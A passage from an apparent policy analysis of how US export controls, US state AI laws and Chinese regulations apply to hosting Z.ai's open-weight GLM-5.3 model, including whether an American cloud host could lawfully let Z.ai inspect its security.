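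A similar letter about GLM-5.3 would achieve much less, because the weights are public and hosts outside the United States could keep serving them. Commerce would face another legal problem, because US export rules generally don't cover technology and software published without restrictions on further distribution. This exclusion may also cover a US company's hosted service for such a model, but that is an inference no court appears to have tested.

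### State laws and the 2024 cloud proposal

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it applies mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 has used the same two thresholds since January 2026. Neither law is likely to cover Z.ai, because its first-half revenue was equivalent to about $284 million a year and training GLM-5.3 probably took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

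Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of developers starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but the audit wouldn't cover an unrelated company that hosts the developer's published weights.

In January 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

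Even that rule would have left a gap, because it covered *infrastructure as a service*, in which customers rent computing power and run software of their choice. That description fits a person who rents a server to run GLM-5.3, but probably not someone who only sends prompts to a finished model. American customers would have been exempt in either case.

### Federal action on open-weight models

In July 2026, the White House reportedly preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. By September, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Liability would give hosts a strong reason to screen customers or drop the models. It could also drive customers to foreign hosts.

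Neither measure appears to have taken effect by early December. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that Washington was relying on narrower steps, such as limits on government purchases.

In November, the Commerce Department introduced a rule that requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. The rule does little to stop someone from running GLM-5.3, which needs only one or two servers with about eight chips each, but it could make it harder for Z.ai to rent the computing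 power to train its next model.

The rule makes data centres learn more about their customers. If a data centre won't provide the necessary information, its chip supplier must assume a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the questions are about where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets, so a small criminal group in an unrestricted country could pass.

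The rule also changes the government's position on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules and calls the new rule a significant exception to that advice. Commerce has now asserted authority over remote access twice in six months, first for models and then for chips.

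Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosts are one possible chokepoint, but a rule that applied only to them would leave out smaller hosts, which Z.ai's clause also leaves out.

### China's rules

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The authorities apply this requirement broadly to public chatbots, and the measures also cover services offered through an API. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 for the Chinese public may therefore need official clearance. The supporting technical standard mostly covers unlawful or discriminatory content, privacy and training data, and doesn't test whether the service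 helps customers build exploit chains. The measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses only internally.

A separate set of rules, in force since September 2021, covers vulnerabilities. Makers of hardware or software must report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules encourage but don't require other people who find flaws to report them to the ministry. A finder generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker.

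The rules don't mention AI, but they also don't depend on how someone found a flaw, so they almost certainly cover findings made with a model, though this is an inference from the wording. If GLM-5.3 finds a flaw in the Linux kernel, Z.ai may tell the kernel's maintainers abroad. Sending the unpublished details to CERT/CC, the American coordinator, could break the rules because CERT/CC doesn't make the software. A Chinese company whose product contains the flawed code would have its own duty to report the flaw within two days of learning of it.

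The rules also prohibit publishing tools made specifically to exploit flaws for harmful purposes. This probably doesn't cover a general programming model, but it might cover a version with its refusals removed if someone in China marketed it for attacks.

### Could an American host let Z.ai inspect it?

A hyperscaler that wants to pass Z.ai's review must also deal with US export controls, because Z.ai is on the US *Entity List*. The Commerce Department added the company, then known in English as Zhipu, in January 2025, saying that its AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Under the Federal Register entry, Z.ai can't receive any goods, software or technology subject to US export rules without a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal.

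Z.ai's place on the Entity List doesn't prohibit Americans from using its products or paying for them. AWS can download GLM-5.3, host it and share revenue with Z.ai without breaching the Entity List, as long as Z.ai receives no controlled items. However, the National Law Review warns that how a company interacts with a Chinese model can itself create a risk of violation.

A security review would send information in the direction that creates export-control risk. Under the export rules, "technology" includes information needed to develop, operate or maintain a product, even an ordinary one. People can disclose that information in a conversation or during a visit, even if the documents stay in Seattle.

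| What the host gives Z.ai | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Security documents it has already published | Lawful, because the rules exclude published information |
| An auditor's list of passes and fails | Probably lawful if it contains no technical detail |
| Test access to the public API | Probably lawful under BIS's older advice, but less certain since June |
| Network diagrams, isolation settings or filter code | Probably needs a licence, which Commerce would probably refuse |
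| Customers' prompts and account records | May break other laws, including limits on sending Americans' bulk personal data to Chinese companies |

Only the first row is reasonably settled. The other rows are inferences from general rules, and a host would want written advice from BIS before relying on them.

Even lawful disclosure could be unwise. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so Z.ai can't guarantee that a host's secrets would stay within the company. American hyperscalers also serve government agencies, whose contracts may prohibit such disclosure. A thorough review would also list the host's weaknesses, and that list would be valuable to any attacker until the host had fixed them.

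These risks are another reason to have an auditor, in this case one outside China, inspect the host and give Z.ai only the results. If Z.ai insisted on seeing more, the host could argue that a demand that it break its own country's law isn't reasonable under the licence.

Because Z.ai is on the Entity List, AWS probably would have needed a licence to let Z.ai's staff inspect its systems in detail, and Commerce was likely to refuse one. The presence of GLM-5.3 on AWS is therefore not good evidence that such an inspection took place. It is more plausible that any review relied on public documents, API tests or an intermediary, or that the contract took the place of a review.
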